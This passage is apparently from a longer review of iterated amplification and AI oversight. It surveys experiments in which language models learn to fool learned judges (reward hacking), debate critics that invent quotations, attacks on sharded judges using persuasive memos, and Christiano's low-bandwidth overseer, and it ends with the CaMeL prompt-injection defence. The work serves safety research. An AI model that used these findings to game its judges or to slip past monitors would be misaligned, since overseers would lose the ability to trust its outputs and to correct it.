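### How quickly a model learns to fool its judge

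Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, asked whether the speed and extent of hacking depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge's ability and the model's. This matters for amplification, which is meant to keep the overseer ahead of the model in every round. If only the gap matters, keeping the same lead gives the same protection in each round. If the judge's own ability matters, later rounds could be safer than earlier ones.

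Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. After initial training on worked solutions, the models solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively. A frozen judge then read each problem and the model's solution, without the correct answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes". At each training step the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and the training method, GRPO, reinforced those that scored above the average for their problem. Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps.

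Wang set each judge's pass mark so that 80% of correct answers passed at the start, then tracked how many wrong answers passed. If F is the share of wrong answers that pass and F₀ is that share at the start, the fooled fraction is

(F − F₀)/(1 − F₀).

It is 0 if the judge does no worse than at the start, and 1 if every wrong answer passes. The table shows seven of the twelve combinations of judge and model. Judge skill is the chance that the judge scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one.

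| Judge | Model in training | Judge skill | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Test accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 192 (estimate) | 0.37 | 33%, 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 44 | 0.67 | 33%, 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 25 | 0.85 | 33%, 21% |
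| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 | 61%, 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 | 61%, 61% |

Wang tested twelve combinations and recorded how often judges accepted test answers in eleven of them. Acceptance had risen by the end in all eleven, but average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the twelve. In the worst case, a small OLMo-2 judge went from accepting 62% of the 0.5B model's answers to accepting all of them, while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

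Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward to check that the judges were responsible. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't good evidence against them. The steep falls under weak judges do count against them.

The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model added these up to 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step was right, and the 7B judge accepted the total.

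Wang compared two pairs of runs to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap between the judge and the model it scored. In one pair, the gap was larger when the 3B Qwen judge scored the 0.5B model than when the 7B judge scored the 1.5B model. The 0.5B model had half fooled its judge after 26 steps, while the 1.5B model took 90. If the gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. The other pair showed the same pattern.

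Across all twelve combinations, more skilful judges tended to have lower fooled fractions (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was weaker and might be zero (−0.30, interval −0.80 to 0.34). Neither measure clearly predicted how soon hacking began, and Wang concedes that twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The larger judge did better within each family, but size was a poor guide across families, as the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters in the table show.

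This is mildly encouraging for amplification, because a more able overseer might hold up longer even if its lead over the model stayed the same. But more able models may be better at finding the overseer's flaws, and results from two small models aren't enough to tell how much that matters.

The judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first, and nothing in the training discouraged the models from drifting far from their starting behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that two ways of restraining the model prevented excessive hacking of a judge on the same kind of problem. Such restraints help a developer during training, but an outsider can still fool the judge as easily as before. Wang also had an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, run the computations and write the paper under his direction.

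Larger judges show a similar pattern. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. A model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. But the panel kept rejecting some of the work that the stronger judge had begun to credit.

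### Which weaknesses training finds

Christiano cared about how hard a weakness is to find, and a judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of that. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept. Before training, they calculated each kind's exposure, which is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

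Suppose a model produces one kind of worthless answer once in 50 attempts, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. A training step with 256 answers will reward it about three times. A second kind, which the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model produces only once in 500 attempts, will earn a reward about once every two steps. The model should therefore learn to exploit the first weakness sooner, although the second looks worse in a test of the judge alone.

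In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, models first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure. The weakness that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Higher accuracy did not always protect a judge. On hard problems, models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless answers in the models' earlier training, because an untouched model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. In runs without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. A judge may therefore have serious weaknesses that the model never stumbles on during training, but an outside attacker can write any input deliberately. Fixing known weaknesses one at a time gave limited protection. In four runs the researchers blocked one kind of worthless answer by rule,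 and each time the model learned to exploit another.

Training against a learned judge sometimes goes well. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to give explanations that a program could check exactly. With a language model as the judge, the true score rose from 0.731 to 0.865, close to the 0.871 reached with the exact checker. The paper's explanation is that training exploits a judge's overly optimistic scores only for behaviour that the model can reach, which fits the exposure result.

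A developer without an exact checker couldn't easily tell such a success from a failure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a developer can't tell from a training run's records which rewarded answers are hacks without further evidence of correctness. In iterated amplification, nothing outside the process defines a good answer, so the amplified group would have to supply that evidence itself. It could do so only if it noticed errors that the judge had missed.

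### Giving the judge an opponent's help

All but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the model in training, and the exception solved about as many problems as the model did. Wang cites *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that was weaker than the model. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The model started slightly below that level and quickly passed it.

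In the baseline, the judge read only the model's solution. Its approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The reward was the average of eight verdicts from the same judge, and averaging across copies that share their errors didn't prevent hacking. One kind of behaviour aimed at the judge appeared in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's weights never changed, but its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as the solutions changed.

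Debate adds a critic, played by the same model, that argues against the solution. The judge reads both the solution and the criticism. If a share r of the judge's verdicts favour the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. Both roles learn together. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer.

With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and the solver stayed near its best accuracy instead of declining. The solver peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers wouldn't know when to stop training. However, they trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent only about half of each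 batch on the solver, so some of the delay in hacking may reflect slower learning.

The critic also hacked the judge. In early trials with no word limit, critics won on almost every problem by writing long responses, which the judge preferred. A limit of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but also restricted what an honest critic could explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead to hacking unless something limits the players.

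With a weaker judge that could not reason and gave only very short verdicts, the baseline failed quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critic alone. Critics still invented quotations and the solver answered with accusations, but the solver's first answers improved.

Debate without training can also help a weak judge. *When does debate help a weak judge* found that it helped mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, provided the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Other results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied a related game in which players learned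 to exploit the weaknesses of the model that estimated their claims, or stopped giving useful information.

Debate is the closest of these methods to amplification, because the judge and critic together do what the judge couldn't do alone. The DeepMind result is therefore some evidence that a group can withstand training pressure better than one of its members. It is weaker evidence about security, because the setup depended on both players trying to win. In a post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They also suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless the training includes something to prevent it.

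### Treating learned weaknesses as a separate problem

Christiano replies to such results that amplification was never meant to remove the weaknesses that training introduces. Daniel Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, credits him with dividing the alignment problem into two parts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes the first as the difficulty of providing a good training signal and the second as the problem of catastrophic failures. Amplification is a proposal for the first part, and in 2018 Christiano listed three techniques for the second.

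Adversarial training searches for bad inputs, as Christiano wanted the amplified group to do, and then trains on whatever it finds. The search may miss failures that later turn up in use. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a thousand years only about ten more. This is why he wanted the defender to be able to look inside the network.

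Verification aims to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. This is hard to prove for large networks, and a worse problem is that nobody can define "badly" exactly. Christiano suggested using a trusted model of the overseer as the definition, which could be slow because the finished system wouldn't have to run it. If people could trust a model of the human overseer at the start, they might be able to verify each round of amplification in turn. He didn't think any of his suggestions for defining bad behaviour was satisfactory on its own.

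Transparency means understanding a network's internal workings well enough to predict when it will fail. Christiano thought a network could do something intelligent and harmful only by using abilities it had also used in training, so studying it on ordinary training data might expose the danger. But he warned against repeatedly training away whatever this reveals, because that could leave only the failures people don't understand.

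His optimism depended on a distinction between malign and benign failures. In a malign failure, the model applies its intelligence to something harmful, while a benign failure is an ordinary mistake. He mainly wanted to rule out malign failures, though he admitted that the distinction can be unclear. If a system slightly misjudges what its user wants, then searches every possible plan for the one that best fits its guess, the small mistake may lead it to search capably for a plan that works against the user.

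The wrong sum in Wang's example is a benign failure, but the behaviour that took over DeepMind's baseline model is closer to a malign one, because the model used its abilities to mislead the judge. A judge's benign mistakes can also help produce malign behaviour in the model it trains. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that if training often rewards a model for getting round what its user intended, the model may learn to do so more generally.

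The amount of protection needed depends on the stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate with a limited error rate might be enough where a few mistakes are acceptable and training continues during use. That argument doesn't cover cases where a single failure would be irreversible.

Christiano thought that all three techniques were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model in training, and he hoped amplification would make that possible. Wang's results suggest that a more capable overseer helps but isn't enough. The 7B judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model, yet the share of the smaller model's wrong answers that it passed still rose from 16% to 47%. However, the judge made quick assessments, whereas Christiano's overseer would have time to investigate, could look inside the model, and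 would be searching for catastrophic behaviour rather than arithmetic mistakes.

### How much hardening has achieved

An early test of adversarial training measured how long people took to find a classifier's failures, which is almost exactly what Christiano wanted to increase. In Redwood Research's *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler et al. (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People then searched for harmful continuations that it missed. Adversarial training tripled the time this took without special tools. When people used a tool the researchers had built to help attackers, the time doubled from 13 minutes to 26.

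The classifier did no worse on ordinary text, but 26 minutes is very little security. The time would have to double sixteen times from 13 minutes to exceed 10,000 hours, and the experiment gives no reason to expect each further round of training to double it again. The paper also acknowledges that the task was simple.

More recent work applies the idea to reward models, which are learned judges that score answers during training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a reward model by editing a bad answer step by step until it scored higher than a good one. They then made the model more robust by combining several kinds of adversarial training. In the table, a failed attack counts as 512 steps, the maximum allowed.

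| Kind of edit | Included in hardening? | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | Yes | 93%, 63% | 98, 276 |
| Changes guided by the judge's weights | Yes | 95%, 65% | 94, 272 |
| Natural-looking word changes | No | 99%, 97% | 49, 83 |

Hardening nearly tripled the work needed to attack with the kinds of edit it had covered, but added only about 70% for the kind it hadn't. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method made a model perfectly robust to any attack. The last row is the most relevant because Christiano wanted protection against weaknesses that no defender has found.

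Hardened reward models worked better for training. The models trained with them drifted less from their starting behaviour, and a separate language model, itself a learned judge, rated their answers better slightly more often, by about 46% to 43% in one comparison, with the rest tied.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found that models trained against a hardened judge could keep improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary training before they were held back by the judge's weaknesses. Their best result was only slightly better. Repeating the hardening made the judge more robust, but using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final model worse. Wang also cites an experiment in which hardening the judge eliminated sudden rises in wrongly accepted answers. The attacks in that experiment used short strings of tokens, whereas the answers that fooled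 Wang's judges looked like normal work.

These gains raise the cap that learning places on security, but they don't remove it. In the earlier model of distillation, L is the time needed to find a weakness that training had introduced. Tripling L would raise the cap from 50 hours to 150. Security could keep growing only if hardening raised L again in every round, including against new kinds of attack, and none of the experiments shows that. The comparison is also loose, because training steps and edits don't convert into hours of an attacker's time.

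The experiments leave out the part of Christiano's proposal that was meant to make attacks harder. In the main studies, each judge read the whole answer, so anything the model wrote could influence the entire decision. Kenton and colleagues also had the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, but one judge still read all the steps together. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell rapidly.

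## Whether very small inputs keep an overseer safe

If a judge reads a whole answer, the model that wrote it can include thousands of misleading words. To address this, Christiano proposed a low-bandwidth overseer, which reads so little that people could search for dangerous inputs in advance.

Saunders thinks Christiano believes that a high-bandwidth overseer, which may read whole documents, would probably fail after some number of rounds. A worker who reads a corrupting argument can pass it to colleagues, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a worker. Everything a low-bandwidth overseer reads, including replies from colleagues, must come from a fixed list.

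### Measuring the complexity of a question

Christiano's argument relies on a measure of how complex a query is. In this measure, kᴬ is the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and k⁰ is the complexity below which queries need no further splitting. He hopes that kᴬ is greater than k⁰. If so, the group could split any query as complex as an attack into pieces that are all too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group would then have to be more complex than the simplest attack on a worker. Building groups out of groups would raise the complexity of the simplest attack again, until nobody could find one.

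To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking someone to pick a query at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. The person might type random letters, ask about an event in their own life, or toss coins to narrow down a subject. Half the time, they pick a query, imagine a group answering it, and choose one of the subqueries that come up. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, then the complexity of Q is

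k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the query is half as probable. A query that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion draws has about 30.

This definition measures roughly how much work an attack takes, because finding a particular query of k bits takes about 2ᵏ random draws. Real attackers don't draw at random, so Christiano extended the definition to an attacker who chooses each query Q with probability η(Q). The complexity of the attacker's choice is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)), which measures how strongly the attacker has selected among random queries. He was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

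### How splitting makes queries simpler

Suppose that answering any query produces N subqueries. The random process spends half its time on subqueries and picks each with probability 1/N. A subquery Q′ therefore comes up with at least this probability:

µ(Q′) ≥ Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N

The sum covers every query Qᵢ that would lead to Q′. For example, "when did [a] happen?" could come from "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?"

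If N is 16, the sum is divided by 32. The subquery is then sure to be simpler than the original query if the original accounts for less than 1/32 of the total probability of all the queries that lead to the subquery. This means that someone who sees only the subquery has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquery has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original to guarantee this.

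If 100 equally likely queries lead to the same subquery, the subquery is at least 100/32 times (about three times) as probable as each query, which makes it at least 1.6 bits simpler. If only one query leads to it, then under the formula it could be up to 5 bits more complex than that query. Christiano thought the real situation was better, because a subquery may also be simple enough for the random process to produce directly.

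If every split reduced the query's complexity by 1.6 bits, the simplest attack on the group would be 1.6 bits more complex than the simplest attack on a worker, and finding it would take about three times as many random draws. Adding a fixed number of bits each round thus multiplies the attacker's work, as security amplification requires. But the attacker chooses the query, so the reduction has to hold for every query above k⁰, not just typical ones.

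### How many queries people could check

Christiano also estimated how thoroughly people could test a careful overseer. Someone who invents a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspected that people deliberately searching for dangerous queries would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Ten people working for a year would then find as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random queries would.

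He therefore thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack, and he would be surprised if any worked on a careful overseer. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and didn't know where in between attacks would appear. These judgments are intuitions about people, and he had no experiment to support them.

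Random sampling is not a complete check, because a query that comes up on average once in 100 million draws has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given set of 100 million. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, tries never to assume that an object's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. Saunders's version avoids that assumption by treating 10⁸ and 10³⁰ as possible sizes for a list of every input the overseer may receive. The sampling version is compatible with Saunders's, because at most 100 million queries can each have a probability of one in 100 million or more.

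Saunders also calculated that a list of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs would allow each input to contain roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, 2 to 7 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 5 to 20 lowercase letters in any order. Greyscale images with 16 shades could have 6 to 24 pixels. Typical English allows more words because the list can omit word combinations that people rarely write.

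Several leading language models accept a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. Even a few tokens would exceed the limits if an attacker could choose them freely, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰ possible pairs and 10³⁰ possible strings of six. Shortening the input is therefore not enough, and the overseer must also reject short strings that aren't on the list.

### Replacing the overseer with a table

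If an overseer can receive only a fixed list of inputs, people can record its response to each one in a lookup table and use the table instead of the overseer. Saunders pointed out that anyone who doubts that many copies of this table could do a task together should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

A table is easier to secure than a network because its entries specify everything it can do and people can check them all, while nobody can test a network on every possible document. However, the fast network that learns from the whole group answers large questions directly, and no list covers all of those, so checking the table doesn't remove the weaknesses that distillation can add to the final model.

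Saunders imagined a research team, led by Alice, that writes a table of 100 million queries meant to capture all human reasoning. For each query, the table lists the subqueries to ask and some simple code for combining the answers. Alternatively, the team could write a manual and train a worker, Bob, to follow it. Bob would act as a compressed version of the table, just as a translator can handle any ten-word sentence without a list of them all.

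Either way, safety comes mainly from the team's preparation. This gives up part of the original appeal of Christiano's approach, that a system taught to reason by people might handle problems its designers had not foreseen. Bob could still understand a question with a typo, but the table would need a separate entry for it. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he concluded that it depended on low-bandwidth oversight.

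### What a complete check would cost

Checking a language model on 10⁸ queries is affordable. Suppose each query and each answer has 100 tokens, and the model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written. Reading the queries would cost $40,000 and writing the answers $200,000, for a total of $240,000. A billion queries would cost $2.4 million, and 10³⁰ queries would cost $2.4 × 10²⁷, which no one could pay.

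That price covers only one answer to each query. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. If a query produces a bad answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. Repeating the whole check 3,000 times would cost $720 million.

The developer could avoid this by storing the checked answers and using them instead of the model. But fixed answers make the workers' wording predictable, and Christiano relied on random wording to protect workers from a magic phrase. Storing several checked answers per query would restore some of the randomness but would require more checking.

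Someone also has to judge the answers. At 30 seconds each, 100 million answers would take people about 830,000 hours. A learned judge could read all the queries and answers for about $80,000, but it has weaknesses too. If it wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand, people could recheck those 100,000 answers in about 830 hours, but they would never see the bad answers it had passed.

Some answers are harmful only in combination, as in Christiano's example about the user's values, and checking each entry separately wouldn't reveal this.

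A model also reads the text it writes. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering a 100-token query, and each of them can affect what follows. The check covers only the reasoning the model wrote during the test. On another run, the model might write something that leads it to a bad answer, even to a query that was checked.

Workers who remember their conversations have a similar problem. If a worker has read three messages, each from a list of 10⁸, there are 10²⁴ possible combinations. A fourth message raises the number to 10³², beyond the level where Christiano felt unsafe. To keep the total at 10⁸ over four messages, each message would have to come from a list of 100. The limit must therefore cover everything a worker can remember at once, and ten words is very little for a whole conversation.

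### Skills that only work on whole inputs

Wei Dai, who discussed the proposal with Christiano at length, objected that people have skills they can't split up. Someone who has learned translation from examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. Asking them about the words one at a time won't recover it.

Christiano accepted the loss of such skills. He calls the result an impoverished overseer, which can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hoped it would still be universal, meaning that enough copies could together become arbitrarily capable at reasoning. The copies could then relearn translation from outside sources, such as dictionaries and human experts.

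He didn't claim to have found a small set of queries that would make this work. If amplification succeeds, he thought there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance it would use a messier one learned from people.

Christiano also sketched how a group might translate a sentence without any worker reading all of it. Workers would list the plausible meanings of each phrase, judge which combinations make sense, and look up how people use similar constructions. Wei Dai replied that this requires explicit knowledge of linguistics, which might be harder to acquire through machine learning than translation itself. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on iterated amplification. Language models can now both translate and analyse grammar, so the example is less troubling than it was, but other tasks may still require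 intermediate skills that are harder to learn than the task itself.

Image recognition raises the same problem. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support the claim about the ears with one about the angle between two lines. If they eventually disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano came to believe the honest debater could win quite easily. Wei Dai answered that this works only for differences people can explain, and people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

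### Learning to be helpful in small pieces

Wei Dai extended the objection to corrigibility, which here means roughly helping users while leaving them in control. A helpful person relies on a lot of knowledge about other people, much of which they can't put into words. They notice when a request is ambiguous and weigh what the user asked for against what the user would want. An overseer that learned only from small pieces might take requests too literally without realising it had misunderstood them.

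The group could try to learn these skills from outsiders, but Wei Dai saw the same difficulty there. Large inputs might corrupt the outsiders, while small inputs might not draw out the knowledge the group needs. He concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano replied that corrigibility, as he used the word, requires less than this. If an assistant asked to make money hacks a bank without knowing that the user would object, Christiano would call this a failure of competence. He would call it a failure of corrigibility if the assistant hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Failures of corrigibility involve actively doing something wrong, so he thought they would be easier to avoid than mistakes about what users want. He hoped the group would become better at understanding users as amplification continued.

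This answers part of the objection, but an overseer that often misunderstands requests is still easy to mislead. Someone can trick it into approving a harmful plan without necessarily carrying out an attack in Christiano's sense, because the overseer may still be trying to cooperate.

### Whether such an overseer could compete

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano cares more than MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, about making aligned AI systems competitive with unaligned ones. A low-bandwidth overseer might not be competitive. In a later exchange with Wei Dai, another alignment researcher thought it unlikely to be, and preferred to filter strange inputs. They also expected the human to drop out of the process fairly quickly, leaving copies of the model to consult each other. The overseer would then be a language model, and if it read whole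 documents, jailbreaks would be direct evidence about its security.

Another critic imagined a series of scientists who each work on a problem for a week. If catching up on earlier work takes the whole week, none of them makes any progress. Christiano answered that a theory can be spread across many workers. For example, each worker could represent a different condition that the theory must satisfy, so nobody needs to understand the whole theory.

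Some discoveries may depend on a flash of insight that can't be split into small pieces. Christiano suggested that a group could replace the insight with a very large search and then evaluate the candidates it finds, so that only the evaluation would have to be split. But a large search may find a candidate that fools the evaluators, so this works only if the evaluation is secure.

He didn't worry about how much work such a search would take, because nobody would run the full group of workers. Training runs only a few workers at a time and uses the distilled model for the rest. Slow reasoning is therefore acceptable if the model can learn to reproduce its results, so Wei Dai's concern about skills that are hard to learn applies here too.

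Wei Dai also suggested a compromise in which a high-bandwidth group designs the core of reasoning for a low-bandwidth overseer. The high-bandwidth group would do less work and see fewer inputs than if it ran the whole system, so it might finish before encountering an attack. But if it did encounter one, it might design a core with a hidden weakness.

### Evidence about short inputs

If Christiano is right, attacks should become much harder to find as inputs become shorter and fewer. Testing this on a language model would mean searching equally hard for attacks at several input lengths and comparing the results. No published experiment appears to have done this, so it is unknown whether limiting a language model to 30-word inputs would make it vastly harder to attack or only slightly harder.

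Very short text can be dangerous. In the study of learned judges mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that a one-token answer could be enough to win a judge's approval. The judge also read the question, so its whole input was longer than one token. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each question has only 100,000 possible one-token answers, and testing them all would cost about $240 at the prices used above. A developer could therefore find every one-token attack on a given question before an attacker did, but couldn't do this for every question unless the questions also came from a short list.

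## Whether splitting the work protects language model systems

Limiting each worker to a few words is an extreme way to split up work. Researchers have tested milder ways on language models, and several tests included an attacker.

### Splitting a judge's checklist

A judge often has to check one piece of work against a long list of requirements. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) divided such lists into groups, gave each group to a separate call to the same model, and collected the verdicts, a method they call sharding. It splits only the list of requirements, so it isn't a direct test of Christiano's idea. Every call still reads the whole work, including anything its author added to promote it. Sharding therefore helps a judge that has too much to check, but it lacks meta-execution's intended protection of keeping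 the attacker's text away from the judge.

The study compared sharding with three alternatives:

- a single call that gives every verdict
- a single call that gives every verdict and can spend as much as all the sharded calls together
- several calls that each give every verdict, with the results pooled

The single call with the larger budget shows whether a gain comes from dividing the list or only from spending more.

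Experts had already graded the work, which included legal documents, reports of clinical trials and attempts to replicate research papers. Akinwande and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the judges agreed with the experts. On a replication with 116 requirements, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 when the grading was sharded and 0.60 in a single call, with or without the larger budget.

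The gain was smaller on legal documents, where sharding scored 0.66 and the single call with the larger budget 0.63. On the clinical reports, which had only 22 questions each, sharding helped the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but left Opus slightly worse than a single call with the larger budget. Very fine splitting wasn't always best. On the replication with 116 requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.86 with groups of 32 requirements and 0.73 with one requirement per call, which also used about 23 times as much input.

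### How sharded judges fared under attack

In one test, the attacker couldn't change the work but could attach a note to it. A model wrote eight notes arguing that the work met every requirement, and the attacker used the one that got the most approvals. The table shows the share of unmet requirements that Opus 4.8 accepted on four replications.

| Replication | Single call, one note | Single call, best of eight notes | Sharded, best of eight notes |
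|---|---|---|---|
| pinn | 8.0% | 30.3% | 4.2% |
| all-in-one | 15.2% | 40.8% | 36.2% |
| rice | 16.6% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| stay | 3.4% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Sharding reduced wrong approvals by nine percentage points on average, but one of the four replications accounted for nearly three quarters of that reduction. In the other three, a sharded judge shown the best of eight notes still gave more wrong approvals than a single call shown one note, so "Prevents" in the paper's title is too strong. On separate pieces of code, choosing among eight descriptions raised the share of faulty patches that a judge passed from 12% to 44%, and sharding made no clear difference.

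A harder test used legal documents and memos that argued for each requirement in turn. The attacker first picked, from six memos, the one that got a single call to accept the most requirements. In a separate test with five rounds, the attacker learned after each round which requirements the judge still rejected and rewrote the memo to target them. Akinwande and colleagues ran these rounds separately against each arrangement, so this attacker adapted to each design. The adaptive columns count every unmet requirement that the judge accepted in at least one round.

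| Arrangement | Best of six, Opus 4.8 | Best of six, Sonnet 4.6 | Adaptive, Opus 4.8 | Adaptive, Sonnet 4.6 | Met requirements rejected (best of six, Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 50.5% | 82.9% | 52% | 96% | 3.8% |
| Sharded | 40.2% | 78.5% | 55% | 96% | 5.7% |
| Sharded, with each requirement split further | 33.7% | 67.6% | not tested | not tested | 16.2% |
| Sharded, with an opposing advocate | 16.3% | 26.3% | 39% | 56% | 26.2% |

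Sharding gave no measurable protection against the adaptive attacker. An opposing advocate, a model call that argues each requirement is unmet, helped more, as a critic did in the debate experiments. But it also made the judge reject about a quarter of the requirements that the work met.

The adaptive tests were small, with 12 documents per arrangement for Opus and 18 for Sonnet. The totals in the table combine approvals from all five rounds, and no single memo achieved them. In the last round alone, Opus accepted 20% of unmet requirements when sharded and 24% with the opposing advocate, so the advocate's advantage over sharding comes from counting all five rounds. Counting them all is reasonable if an attacker can resubmit work and keep each approval.

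The arrangement closest to Christiano's proposal split each requirement into two to four smaller checks. A further call combined the answers without rereading the work, much as one of his workers relies on colleagues' reports. This cut wrong approvals somewhat compared with plain sharding, but nearly tripled the share of met requirements that Opus rejected. The calls that made the smaller checks still read the whole work. Akinwande and colleagues didn't try the adaptive attack on this arrangement, so the study doesn't show whether splitting the judgement itself makes a determined attacker's job harder.

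Without an attacker, splitting requirements further reduced agreement with the experts in seven of eleven combinations of model and data. It clearly helped where a requirement divided into parts that a judge could verify. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is an open question which tasks can usefully be split, and how to keep sight of what the overseer is meant to judge when they are.

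The step that combines the answers doesn't need a language model. In *FormalJudge* (2026), models extract simple facts and a logic solver combines them. This method improved on ordinary model judges by an average of 16.6%. Text can't persuade the solver, but a model still has to translate ordinary language into formal statements, and the paper traces the method's remaining failures to that translation.

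### Passing untrusted text by reference

Prompt injection works because a model reads its user's instructions and untrusted text together. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the two apart. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three main parts. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns values such as names or dates. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, stores the values as variables, and tags each one with its source and who may read it. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks these tags against the developer's rules.

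One of their examples is a program for a harmless request. A user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at 3pm, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

1. The planning model writes a three-line program before anything opens the channel. The program fetches the messages, finds Bob's address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages and stores them in a variable called "messages", tagged as untrusted.
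3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores it as "email", which is also untrusted because it came from the messages.
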